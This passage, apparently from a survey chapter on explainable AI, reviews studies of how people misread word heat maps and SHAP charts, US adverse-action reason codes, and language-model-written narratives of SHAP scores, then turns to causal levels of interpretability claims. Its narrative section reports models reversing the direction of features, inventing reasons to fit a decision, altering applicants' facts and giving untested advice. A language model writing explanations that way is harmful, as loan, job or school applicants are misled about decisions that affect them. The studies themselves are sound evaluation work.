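Schuff and colleagues studied the first mistake. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with each word on a red background. They presented the strength of the red as the word's importance to a model that classifies sentiment. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important), giving 7,500 ratings in total.

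The researchers coloured the words using random scores instead of a model's, and drew new scores for each participant. With real scores, long words might tend to be darker because they carry more of the meaning, and it would be hard to tell whether people responded to the length or the colour. With random scores, colour doesn't depend on length. If people go only by the colour, two words of the same shade should get the same average rating, whatever their length. The researchers could therefore test whether irrelevant properties of a word changed its rating without knowing the "correct" rating for its shade.

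They separated these properties with a statistical model called an ordinal generalised additive mixed model. It assumes that each rating comes from a hidden impression of importance, which is a sum:

$$\text{impression} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + \text{person} + \text{sentence}$$

Each $f$ is a curve that the model estimates from the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The last two terms allow for people who rate everything highly and for sentences that tend to get high ratings. Thresholds then convert the impression into a rating from 1 to 7.

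Colour had by far the largest effect, so people did broadly read the scores as intended. But other things also changed their ratings:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise but not the fall.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones of the same colour.
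- Ratings crept up over the 150 sentences. The researchers suspect that people started cautiously, to leave room for more extreme cases.
- A word got a lower rating if other words in its sentence were darker. One participant explained that they had counted four levels of highlighting and rated a word 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest.

The participants' comments show that the ratings don't measure perception alone. One person gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color". They perceived the colour but overruled it, which may be reasonable when the colours are random and often make no sense. Using random colours isolates the reader's part, but it may also have encouraged people to rely on their own judgement.

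Two further studies help with this problem. In one, 25 German speakers gave 3,750 ratings for a supposed fact-checking model, again with random scores. In the other, 60 people gave 9,000 ratings of English reviews coloured by real Integrated Gradients scores. A third of those ratings were for the ordinary colours, and the rest were for two alternative displays.

| Did it affect ratings? | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
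|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order of presentation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
| Position, capital letters, grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

Only word length mattered in all three studies. "No" means that the researchers found no significant effect, but the later studies had fewer ratings for the ordinary colours, so they could have missed small effects. In the German results, writing a word entirely in capitals raised ratings by roughly one point on the seven-point scale (1.9 units, where the thresholds between ratings are about 1.7 units apart), though with a wide margin of error. Capitalising only the first letter, as German does with every noun, raised them by about a quarter of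 a point.

### Bar charts and corrected colours

If long words look more important because their coloured area is larger, a display whose area doesn't depend on word length should help. Schuff and colleagues put a bar of fixed width above each word, with its height showing the score. The effect of word length disappeared. People also gave somewhat lower ratings overall, which is neither better nor worse, since no rating is correct for a given score.

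Their other remedy was to change the colours to compensate for the expected mistakes. They used the statistical model from the first study to predict how important a word would seem in its sentence and how important the same colour would seem in a neutral reference context. They made the word's colour paler if the first prediction was higher and darker if it was lower. They repeated these steps one word at a time, because changing one colour also changes the ranks of the others.

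Correcting the colours worked less well than using bar charts. The correction removed the drift in ratings over time, but that drift wasn't significant with the ordinary colours in the same study, so there may have been little to correct. Word length still affected ratings, though in a different way. Neither remedy helped with most of the other factors, including the tendency to judge colours relative to the rest of the sentence. The correction is also based on the average reader, but people differ in how much their own opinion of a word affects their rating. Bar charts seem safer because they don't require altering the scores shown.

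### "New" and "York"

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked whether a word's colour also affects how important its neighbours seem, for example whether a dark red "New" makes a pale pink "York" seem more important. They repeated the earlier design with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed the ratings of 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw real SHAP scores. Two words counted as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often.

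When the scores were random, readers' importance ratings for a word in a phrase shifted towards the score of the word on its left, at least when the rated word's own score was moderate. For example, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important. A dark neighbour outside the phrase had the opposite effect, making the rated word seem less important by contrast.

These neighbour effects were weak. The F statistic for each factor compares its effect with the noise in the data. It isn't a direct measure of size, but it differed greatly between factors: 581 for colour, 16 for word length, and at most 1.5 for any kind of neighbour. Two of the three significant neighbour effects were also close to the usual 0.05 cut-off, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.049.

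With SHAP scores, words on the left no longer had a detectable effect. Only words on the right within the same phrase did, so "York" could affect "New" but not the other way round. Jacovi and colleagues still see the same general pattern, and they suggest that the direction changed because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words are related. The safer conclusion is that neighbours can have a small influence, but nobody can yet predict its direction. The paper calls its results a "proof of existence" for one common setting.

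It's also debatable whether the "New York" effect is a mistake. A reader who moves some importance from "New" to "York" misperceives the score for "York" but may be right about the model, which could well be responding to the name of the city.

### Who marked the text, and why?

People highlight a passage for a reason, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that people look for such a reason in a model's highlights too. They call this social attribution, a term from psychology for explaining behaviour by someone's beliefs and goals, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers attributed emotions and intentions even to moving geometric shapes.

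According to Jacovi and Goldberg, a reader could take a highlight as either a summary or evidence. If it's a summary, the model first selected the important words and then based its decision on those words alone. If it's evidence, the model decided first, perhaps using the whole text, and then selected words that support the decision. The difference matters to someone who wants to dispute the result, because a word without a highlight had no influence if the highlight is a summary, but may have had a lot if it's evidence.

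Their main example concerns systems built to match the first reading. One component selects some words, and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers usually call these highlights faithful because the second component receives nothing else. But suppose a review praises a film about the history of Iran and adds that the reviewer was disappointed by how short it was. The first component has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative. It has also learned to imitate human highlights, and people wouldn't give "Iran" as a reason, so it selects "disappointed" instead. The second component then predicts a negative review. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction, but a reader who takes the highlight as a summary will conclude that the country played no part.

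The film review is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights in real systems could carry hidden information. They trained a separate classifier to guess a system's verdict from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, the classifier was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. They acknowledge this doesn't prove that the second component used the positions.

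They propose reversing the order, so that the model first predicts from the full text. Another component then selects words, and the system checks that these words alone lead to the same prediction. This supports reading the selected words as evidence, but only in the sense that they are sufficient for the prediction. In the OR model, "great" would pass the check even though deleting it changes nothing, so a reader who thinks the highlighted word was decisive would still be wrong.

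An ordinary heat map of SHAP scores supports neither reading. Software calculates the scores from the model's outputs, so they aren't a summary that the model worked from, and usually nobody has checked that the darkest words are enough to produce the prediction. Readers have to decide for themselves what the colours mean, and Schuff and colleagues suggest that they do this by imagining how they would reason. The participant who doubted the full stop fits this account. So does another who rated a faintly coloured surname 1 and commented that the AI "probably didn't even notice the last name", as if it were skimming the review. But Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is conceptual, and a few comments don't show how common each reading is.

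### Reading the chart correctly and concluding too much

*Explanation Navigator* measured the second mistake directly. The researchers interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a fictional applicant for a higher credit limit. All nine could tell from a SHAP chart which features had the most impact and whether each had raised or lowered the applicant's score. Four also used the chart to predict what would happen if a feature increased. One reasoned that because three features had counted against the applicant, their values must be too low and should go up. This inference fails for the same reason it failed for the parabola $x^2$.

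Showing people more explanations didn't reliably help. When the dashboard also included a chart of how the output changes with each feature, participants tended to stick with the explanation they liked best. Some took agreement between two charts as proof that they had read the first one correctly.

The researchers then ran an online study with 316 people, about half of whom saw SHAP charts. Each person answered ten questions, and every question had the option "cannot tell from this explanation". That was the correct answer to six of them. People who saw only the chart and a brief note about it answered 67.6% of the other four correctly, but only 49.3% of all ten. Their accuracy on the six unanswerable questions was therefore

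$$\frac{10 \times 49.3 - 4 \times 67.6}{6} \approx 37\%$$

So most answers to these questions were claims the chart couldn't support. The 67.6% is also not very high for questions that asked only what the chart displayed.

Other participants first practised with a chatbot that told them when a question went beyond the chart and why. The same calculation gives about 50% for them on the unanswerable questions. When the chatbot also provided an explanation that did answer the question, the figure was about 73%. The chatbot wasn't available during the test, so people had learned something about what SHAP charts can show. Greater suspicion may explain part of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because they also did better on the questions the chart could answer. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without a chatbot.

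In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can work out the rule a model follows from a heat map. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Lines in one class contained a peak and lines in the other contained a valley, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map was meant to show which stretch of the line the AI had used. Some participants saw the correct stretch highlighted, while others saw a highlight that the researchers had shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the correct stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines.

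Participants shown fully correct heat maps were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62.5% at 85% overlap, but the difference between these two results is too uncertain to interpret. At the two lower overlap levels, accuracy was close to chance. Of the 51 people shown fully correct heat maps, 23 answered at least 16 of the 20 questions correctly, while many others did little better than guessing.

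Twelve of those 23 also described the rule correctly, so some people do come to understand a model from a heat map. Of the other 11, nine named a wrong pattern and two named none, although Baer and colleagues note that such patterns are hard to put into words. A correct heat map shows where to look but not how the model uses what is there, and people had to work that out from the feedback. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With the least accurate heat maps, nobody got more than 75% right, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

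### Do better benchmark results help people?

Researchers mostly use computational benchmarks to choose between attribution methods. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the variants of Shapley values that do best on these benchmarks are also the most useful. Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases about card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short, automatically generated sentences about those features. They decided whether the case was risky, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

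The eight variants differed only in how they filled in missing features. The display was always the same, and reviewers didn't know which variant they were seeing. The last three columns of the table give odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to cases with no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| Missing features replaced by | Benchmarks | Clarity | Accuracy | Confidence |
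|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Best on deletion | 0.57 | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Averages | Poor on stability | 1.17 | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Evenly spread values | Most stable | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Values from other cases, drawn together | Balanced | 1.18 | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Values from other cases, each drawn separately | Balanced | 1.52 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Values that fit the remaining features | Credit spread most widely | 1.23 | 0.99 | 1.58 |
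| Values that would change the prediction | Spread out and unstable | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Values from cases with certain model outputs | Best on insertion and sparsity | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.30 |

The deletion test here removes features and tracks how quickly the model becomes uncertain, while the insertion test adds features back. Sparsity means that a few features get most of the credit. The variants that scored best on these measures were among those that reviewers found most confusing. The clearest variant samples each feature separately. This ignores the relationships between features, so it creates more unrealistic cases than sampling them together.

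No variant significantly improved accuracy, but this doesn't show that explanations are useless. If people are right 80% of the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.19 would raise that to about 83%, with a margin of error from roughly 77% to 87%. The reviewers also always saw the model's risk score, so an explanation could improve their accuracy only by adding something the score didn't provide.

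Confidence rose significantly for several variants even though accuracy didn't. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Their worry is reasonable, but people can become more confident without following the model when it is wrong.

Across individual cases, none of the benchmark measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with less confidence. This may be partly because the chart always showed four bars, so a sparse explanation didn't give reviewers less to read. The deletion test is meant to check whether scores match the model, so failing to predict clarity doesn't count against it. An accurate account of a strange model may well be confusing. The researchers recommend keeping the benchmarks for debugging.

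The study measured decisions and opinions, so it can't show whether reviewers misperceived the bars or drew unsupported conclusions from them. Studies that only ask people what they think have the same limit, because someone can call a chart clear and still misunderstand it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations against the EU's data protection law. One said that a SHAP chart made the model understandable, while two others thought it could mislead. Some thought that a customer who didn't understand the chart could still use it to contest a decision, because it would at least show where to ask further questions.

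*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asked people about explanations from a system that detects fake reviews. Most participants disliked highlighted words, though a few found them useful for a quick look. One wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". Others suggested combining highlights with a written explanation.

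## What is gained and lost when scores are put into sentences?

American lenders were putting scores into words long before SHAP existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, according to which people benefit from learning, for example, that they haven't lived in the area long, have just changed jobs or already have too much debt. An applicant can dispute such a reason without understanding the scoring system.

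### Reason codes

Lenders typically choose the reasons they give applicants from a fixed list of phrases, called reason codes. Software takes the features that counted against the applicant, ranks them by score, and looks up a phrase for each of the top few. Because the list is fixed, the lender can check every phrase in advance.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. No set number of reasons is required, but more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without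 adding that the residence was too short.

A reason that names a feature without saying whether its value was too high or too low is less useful, but harder to get wrong. If a model's risk estimate fell and then rose with length of residence, "length of residence" could be an accurate reason even when "length of residence is too short" was false.

The ranking depends on the comparison group, and the commentary accepts two. A lender can look for the factors where the applicant falls furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 60 points and needs 84:

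| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 28 | 8 | 25 | 5 |

The main reason is length of residence in the first comparison and payment history in the second. The applicant sees only the phrase and can't tell which comparison produced it. The phrase also doesn't show what would have led to approval. Even with 22 points for residence, this applicant would have had 72 in total, and the lender would still have refused.

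When a system adds up points, each shortfall is a Shapley value with the sign reversed, and the comparison group is the baseline. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but a model with interactions has no separate points for each factor, so a lender who uses SHAP on it has nothing to compare the results with. The rule that reasons must describe factors actually scored seems to favour independent filling, because conditioning can give credit to a column that the model doesn't use.

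### The rules in late 2026

Lenders still have to give reasons, but they now have less official guidance on how to do so with complex models. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on the notices that give these reasons, one about decisions based on complex algorithms and one about the use of its sample forms. The Federal Register (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn circulars in court.

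The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself in April 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes three main changes, which took effect on 21 July. They concern policies that unintentionally harm a group, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes. None of these changes concerns the duty to give reasons. Two organisations sued over the changes in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

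From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used in refusing them, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A full list could expose a mistake that a notice with four reasons leaves out, but it wouldn't show which data mattered.

The advocacy group Better Markets faults a federal bank regulator's AI guidance for ignoring algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). But even a clear reason can hide discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. "Employment history" could therefore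 be an accurate reason for a discriminatory refusal.

### From a table to a narrative

Researchers now often have a language model write the explanation, which they call a narrative. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) describe the usual steps in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. A predictive model assesses an applicant, and software computes SHAP scores and keeps the three features with the largest absolute scores. A prompt then gives the language model these scores, a description of what SHAP scores mean, the predicted probability, the threshold for refusal, and the applicant's details alongside figures for accepted applicants. The language model writes up to 250 words addressed to the applicant.

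A narrative can give a loan applicant some context that a reason code lacks. The code might be "length of loan", while the narrative can add that the applicant asked for 48 months and that approved applicants asked for about 18 on average. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite earlier work in which both lay people and experts preferred narratives to the SHAP output and found them easier to understand.

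But the prompt forbids the language model from quoting the SHAP scores, so readers don't see their exact sizes. The prompt also requires it to explain why the features mattered and what the applicant should do next. A SHAP table contains neither the reasons nor the advice, so the language model has to supply them from other details in the prompt or from general knowledge.

### Checking rank, sign and value

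*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system that automatically checks narratives and has them rewritten. One language model writes the narrative. A second extracts each feature's rank in importance, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, and its value for the person. A simple program compares these with the SHAP table, and the first model gets a list of mismatches to correct.

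For $M$ narratives with $n$ features each, the accuracy for rank, sign or value is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{Mn}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the extracted item matches the table and 0 if it doesn't. In one of their examples, a narrative about a student covers four features. It swaps the ranks of past failures and going out, gives the wrong number for going out, and reverses the effect of weekend drinking. Its rank accuracy is therefore 50%, and its sign and value accuracies are 75%.

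Value accuracy figures from different papers aren't directly comparable, because papers can treat values missing from a narrative differently. He and Martens count a missing value as correct, since a writer may reasonably put "many" instead of a number. Van den Bulck and colleagues leave missing items out of the calculation. If a narrative states only one of four values and gets it wrong, its value accuracy is 75% by the first method and 0% by the second.

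The researchers tested the system on 100 narratives from five datasets, choosing the worst of four initial batches to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the simplest design, which told the writer only where the errors were, the number of narratives containing errors fell from 30 to 3 over three rounds. A design that also explained how to correct the errors left 9 narratives with errors, but the researchers ran each design only once with this model, so the difference could be due to chance.

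Adding a language model to suggest improvements to the text's flow lowered rank accuracy on four of the five datasets. One narrative called a father's job the most influential factor and said it "slightly" raised the chance of passing. The reviewing model suggested deleting "slightly" as a contradiction. But the largest of several small scores is still small, and the deletion would remove the only indication of the score's size. None of the three accuracy measures would detect the loss, because the one for "value" checks the person's value for the feature, not the size of its score.

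### When the writer expects something else

Van den Bulck and colleagues used the same kind of check to test whether narratives are equally accurate for different social groups. They trained models on four datasets, about German loans, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and US law students, leaving out protected attributes such as sex, age and race. From each dataset they took 100 people who received an unfavourable prediction. Five language models wrote narratives about these people under three conditions: with the protected attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one attribute swapped for a different value. A sixth model extracted the ranks, signs and values from the narratives. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

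The table gives accuracy in percent when the prompt included the true protected attributes.

| Writer | Sign: German loans | Sign: Saudi employees | Sign: students | Sign: law | Sign: all | Value: all | Rank: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 91.7 | 95.3 | 94.4 | 99.8 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 81.0 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 97.3 | 89.7 | 95.0 | 80.5 |
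| Ministral 14B | 67.8 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 92.8 | 76.2 | 92.9 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 89.2 | 71.2 | 95.5 | 72.5 |

The language models copied values fairly reliably, but the smaller ones often reversed signs. The German loan data was the hardest because some details that sound bad had favourable scores: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". These three accounted for 43% of the sign errors on this dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. An applicant who reads that a "critical" history hurt the application will probably believe it, even though the loan model counted it in their favour.

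Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors "plausible falsehoods" and found two mechanisms behind them. In the first, the language model's prior associations override the score. One to five years of work experience was favourable for every Saudi employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini presented it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases, explaining that more experience goes with stability and commitment. This amount of experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%). As a result, the narratives gave the right sign for the most important feature for 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

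The difference didn't come from the writer responding to age or sex itself. When the researchers relabelled young employees as older and kept everything else the same, accuracy on this feature fell only from 34% to 32%. A writer that treats everyone the same way can still mislead one group more often when the details that lead to its mistakes are more common in that group.

In the second mechanism, the writer invents a reason to fit the decision. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing, yet the writer still had to explain why they needed remedial classes. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B presented strengths as risks, for instance describing students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes also changed the facts, describing employees who had outside job offers as having received few.

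This is partly due to the prompt. The researchers assigned remedial classes to anyone with a predicted risk of failing of at least 10%, but SHAP scores compare a prediction with the average output. Suppose the average risk is 30% and a student's features lower it to 15%. The student is still assigned remedial classes, even though all the important scores can be favourable. The writer then has to explain why the risk was too high using scores that show why it was below average.

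Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-4.1 showed significant differences in accuracy between groups, but their narratives differed between groups in other ways. Claude's narratives for 38% of non-white law applicants stated that protected attributes had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. Because the narratives had a word limit, these disclaimers seem to take space from the explanation. Narratives with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for narratives without one. GPT-4.1's narratives to boys were less positive than those to girls. Removing the protected attributes from the prompt mostly fixed these problems but not the sign errors of the smaller models. The study covers one prompt and relatively old language models,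 and the researchers expect accuracy to keep improving.

### A perfect match with an unsupported claim

A narrative can match its table perfectly on these measures and still make claims that the table doesn't support. In one narrative about a German applicant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% for rank, sign and value. It correctly ranked the 48-month loan first and correctly described the "critical" credit history as favourable. But it then advised the applicant, without support from the table, that "the most impactful step" would be to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally close to 18 months.

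The 18-month figure was only the average among approved applicants, and the prompt didn't include the model's prediction for a loan of that length. The applicant's predicted risk was 70% and would have to fall below 25% for approval, but nobody had tested whether a shorter loan would lower it that far. Claude also suggested borrowing less, although the loan amount wasn't among the three features whose scores it had received. The perfect accuracy isn't evidence that the advice is good, though it may well be.

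An invented row shows why the check can't detect the problem:

| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP score for predicted risk | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of loan | 36 months | +12 percentage points | 1 |

A writer could turn it into either of these sentences:

- **Within the score:** "Your 36-month loan was the largest factor, and SHAP attributes to it 12 percentage points towards a higher predicted risk than average."
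- **Beyond the score:** "Your 36-month loan was the largest factor because long loans cause people to default, and choosing 24 months would lower your predicted risk."

The extracted information is the same for both: length of loan, first place, raised the risk, 36 months. Both sentences therefore get full marks.

Yet the second sentence could be false in two ways. Suppose the model adds 20 percentage points of risk for any loan longer than 18 months, and 40% of past applicants had such loans. The average addition is then 8 points, and with independent filling the score is $20 - 8 = 12$. Cutting the loan to 24 months leaves the predicted risk unchanged, while cutting it to 18 months lowers it by 20 points. The claim about what causes defaults could also be wrong if people who already have money problems tend to choose longer loans. To check the sentence, someone would also have to extract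 the claims about 24 months and about defaults, then test the 24-month claim by running the model and the default claim with evidence about borrowers.

A narrative can also match the table and still misdescribe the model. When He and Martens measure faithfulness, they assume that the SHAP scores are themselves fully faithful. In the two-feature regression described earlier, SHAP gives a score of zero to the only feature that matters for the prediction, so a narrative that left this feature out would match the table.

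### Do narratives help anyone predict or decide?

Besides checking whether a narrative is accurate and readable, researchers can test whether it improves someone's judgement. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote narratives for 60 weekly forecasts from the SHAP scores, using a method that had earned high quality ratings in earlier work. The same two models then acted as judges in place of human readers, making 2,730 judgements across five experiments. In the comparisons below, the judges always had the input data and SHAP scores, so the narrative was the only addition.

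| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five other weeks, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast based on abnormal data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

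Only the last difference was statistically significant. The first four results had wide margins of error, so they don't rule out a moderate benefit. The second experiment also included narratives written for the wrong week. The judges were right 45.8% of the time with these, about as often as with narratives for the correct week.

For the abnormal data, the researchers changed past records to make consumption look low in cold weeks and high in warm weeks. The narratives described the resulting SHAP scores as if nothing were unusual, and the judges missed the problem more often. With normal data, narratives raised the share of forecasts that the judges correctly called reliable from 95.0% to 98.3%. These results suggest that narratives made the judges more willing to trust any forecast, which is harmful when the data is wrong.

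Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that narratives raise confidence whatever their content, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the second experiment, average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right narrative and to 3.90 with the wrong one, and the second increase fell just short of significance. In the first experiment, adding the narrative to the scores and accuracy figures did not significantly raise the judges' confidence. The judges were language models, which the researchers acknowledge may not respond as people do, so the experiments did not test whether such narratives help people decide.

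*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared attribution scores put into words with explanations that a model gives of its own answers. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted how each model would answer a second question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the first answer and then with one. The test covered 1,204 pairs of questions. The figures show how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

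| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Highest-scoring sentence and its top tokens, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Highest-scoring token, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution results rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The model's own explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
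| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Quoting the most important sentence helped a lot, whereas naming the most important token hardly helped. Having GPT-4o mini turn the attribution results into more fluent prose, instead of using a plain template, removed most of that benefit. The models' step-by-step reasoning helped most, but explanations they wrote after answering did much worse than the quoted sentence.

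An explanation can produce a large gain without revealing much about the particular model. When GPT-5 mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when it predicted Llama's own answers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage that would help predict any model's answers. The same may be true of the highest-scoring sentences, since directing someone to the right part of a passage makes it easier to guess what any competent reader would answer.

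## Does the same gap arise for scores given to parts inside a model?

We may learn more about the passage than about the model by watching the model's answers, so some researchers look inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing on a long list of numbers called activations. Layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of thousands of learned features, with only a few active at a time. They score these internal parts by how well the parts' activations predict something, such as whether a review is positive, or by how much editing the parts changes the output. They often write that a part "encodes" sentiment or "controls" refusals, which goes beyond what the score measures, much as calling a word important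 does.

### Three levels of causal question

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Their running example is a model that should refuse harmful requests. Let $h$ be the activations of one layer, $y$ the model's response (refusing or complying), and $x_0$ a particular prompt.

| Level | Question | In symbols | Claim that the answer can support |
|---|---|---|---|
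| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$ | "Refusal is decodable from this layer." |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y)$ | "Editing this layer changes refusals on the prompts we tested." |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Would it have refused with other activations? | $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$ | "On this prompt, that edit would have produced a refusal." |

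The word *do* marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than observes. Evidence from one level doesn't generally support a claim at a higher one. Activations can predict refusal perfectly even if the rest of the model ignores them, just as a copy of a table column can predict an output that depends only on the original column. An edit can also have an average effect of zero even though it changes the output on every prompt, because opposite effects on different prompts cancel.

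Joshi and colleagues put input attribution scores, including SHAP and LIME, on the lowest level. This seems too strict for occlusion scores, since their examples of interventions include changing the prompt.

They are also rather pessimistic about the highest level, where they consider most claims unverifiable without controlled supervision. A counterfactual normally takes three steps: work out the background conditions, change one thing, and predict the result with the background held fixed. This is hard in medicine because nobody can give a patient a drug and also see how the same patient would have done without it. But researchers can run the same input through a network twice. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a fixed input and a fixed edit always give the same output, and *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) carries out all three steps on simple networks. If a language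 model picks its words at random, researchers can reuse the random numbers. So it is often easy to check what a stated edit would have done on one prompt, but much harder to show that the edited activations represent "refusal" or that no other part does the same job.

### A sufficient part need not be a necessary one

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question. Joshi and colleagues compare the estimand a claim requires with the one the experiment identifies, meaning the one whose value the evidence can determine.

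One of their case studies concerns activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two prompts and copy the activations of some set of parts $S$ from one run into the other. If the output changes, they often call $S$ "the mechanism" for the behaviour. The experiment identifies a change in the average output:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S), x)\bigr] \neq \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[p(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

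Calling $S$ the mechanism suggests that the model needed it, which requires a different quantity:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

This says that on the prompt $x_0$, the output would have been different without $S$.

Suppose a model has to repeat a name, and either of two attention heads, A and B, can supply it. On a prompt without the name, neither head is active and the model fails. Copying in A's activations from a successful run makes the model succeed, so A is sufficient. But if we switch off A on the prompt with the name, B still supplies it and the output doesn't change. The heads behave like "great" and "superb" in the OR model. If the model needed both heads, copying in A's activations alone would have no effect, and a researcher might wrongly dismiss A.

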